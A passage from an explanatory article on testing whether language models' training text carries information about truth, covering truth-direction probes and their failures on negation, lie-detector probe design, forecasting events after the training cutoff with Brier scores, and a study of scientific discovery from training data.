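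Burns and colleagues often reported accuracy above 80%, but the average was only 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as the GPT models. Krestnikov lists several other studies that found directions related to truth, including work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether such probes still worked when the statements changed slightly. They used LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta, and began with a method Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had developed using labelled statements. Probes trained on some subjects, such as animals and cities, identified true statements about another subject 69% to 97% of the time, and 81% to 83% when that subject was scientific facts.

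The researchers then added "not" to the scientific statements, which made the true ones false and the false ones true. The same kind of probe was right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Even after training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies, the probes were right only 53% to 60% of the time. The probes were probably detecting something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in negative ones.

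Burns and colleagues' method did no better, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. In most cases, the probe had learned which sentence in each pair contained a negation. Detecting negation is enough to score every pair consistently without any information about which sentence is true.

Researchers have since reported better results on some statements and new failures on others. A probe by Ravfogel and colleagues separated true from altered statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers of Llama-3-8B. But the probe Namjoo and colleagues trained on a smaller model had mostly learned the style of true answers.

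*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes training examples designed to prevent this kind of shortcut. Some pair a statement such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" with a false version, and others add negations. A third kind includes instructions to give the opposite of the true answer to a yes/no question. The researchers still label the true answer as honest, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting which answer follows the instructions.

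On these examples, a probe that detects what most texts say would do as well as one that detects truth, because nearly every text that mentions Krasnodar's location puts it in Russia. Checking for logical consistency can't tell these probes apart. The probability that a statement is true and the probability that it is false add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the same holds for the probability that it is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed".

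Either kind of probe would be evidence that the text was informative. If a probe detects only what most texts say and still identifies true statements more often than chance, what most texts say must be true more often than chance. The difference between the two kinds matters for whether a model can be right where most texts are wrong.

To tell whether a probe detects truth or only what most texts say, researchers need questions on which most texts are wrong. Suppose the majority is right on 95 of a test's 100 questions. A probe that follows the majority perfectly will score 95%, only slightly below a perfect truth detector. On a test of only questions like the other five, it would score zero. Researchers would have to search the training corpus to confirm that the false answers were more common, and vary the wording so that a probe couldn't rely on style.

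Even a probe that passed this test might not have found anything like a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires coherence, uniformity and use as well as accuracy. Researchers can test use by changing the pattern that the probe found and seeing whether the model's answers change.

### Predicting what happens after the text ends

A model can't have copied the outcome of an event that happened after all its training text was written. If it predicts such events better than someone who knows only how often they usually happen, its training text probably contained information about their causes. For example, cracks make a bridge more likely to close, but reports of cracks would help predict closures only if what people wrote depended on the condition of the bridges.

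The Brier score is one way to score the forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Herrmann and Levinstein note that people paid according to this kind of score expect to earn most by reporting the probabilities they really believe.

Suppose that 35% of the events in a test happen. A forecaster who knows only this figure should give every event 35%, which leads to a score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.228. Suppose a model instead gives half the events a probability of 60% and the other half 10%, and these turn out to be the right frequencies. Its score is

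½(0.6 × 0.4) + ½(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.165.

If the model's training text had been random with respect to truth, the model shouldn't be able to distinguish the events in one half from those in the other, and on average it would score no better than 0.228.

The researchers have to make sure that the model had no access to the outcomes. Someone may have edited an old web page after the event, or the developers may have used newer text in later training. A chatbot that searches the web could look up the result. The wording of a question can also hint at the answer, since people rarely ask whether a minister will resign unless there are already rumours. A single election can also decide 50 questions, so 50 right answers may be little better evidence than one.

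A model could also do well by repeating an expert's published forecast. This would show the expert's text was informative, but not that the model had inferred anything itself.

A related test is whether models can make scientific discoveries. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and DNA sequence changes that would produce given patterns of gene activity. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched an answer in a test set newer than the model's original training data.

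Models made more discoveries when their training data contained more facts that appeared only once. The theory of false answers about birthdays predicts the opposite, because it treats every unseen statement as equally unlikely to be true. In chemistry, though, known materials make some unknown ones more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that if each plausible candidate has a 10% to 25% chance of being right, a model that proposes such candidates will average between one discovery for every nine errors and one for every three.

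The experiment shows that a model can extend a pattern in accurate scientific data. It is weaker evidence about ordinary web text, because the researchers trained the models further on specialised data before testing them.

### How much each result would prove

Success in these tests is stronger evidence than failure. By the data processing inequality, a base model can beat chance on new questions only if the text it learned from was informative. If it does badly, the text may still be informative, because the model may be too small or trained too little. Only an audit with a large enough sample could show that the text is close to noise on some subject.

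| Test | If the text is random with respect to truth | If the text is informative | What else could look like a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of random claims | Share of right claims is at the chance level | Share is usually above it | Wrong chance level, or errors shared with the records |
| Training on original and shuffled facts | Both models are equally poor on independent records | The model trained on the original does better | Shuffling damages other abilities |
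| Recall and confidence of base models | Facts that more documents state, and more confident answers, are no more accurate | Both are more accurate | Test answers in the corpus, or an answer key that shares its errors |
| Probes of internal numbers | Probes do no better than guessing on new facts | Probes do better than guessing | Clues from style or negation |
| Forecasts of later events | No better than the usual frequency of such events | Better than the usual frequency | Leaked outcomes, or hints in the questions |
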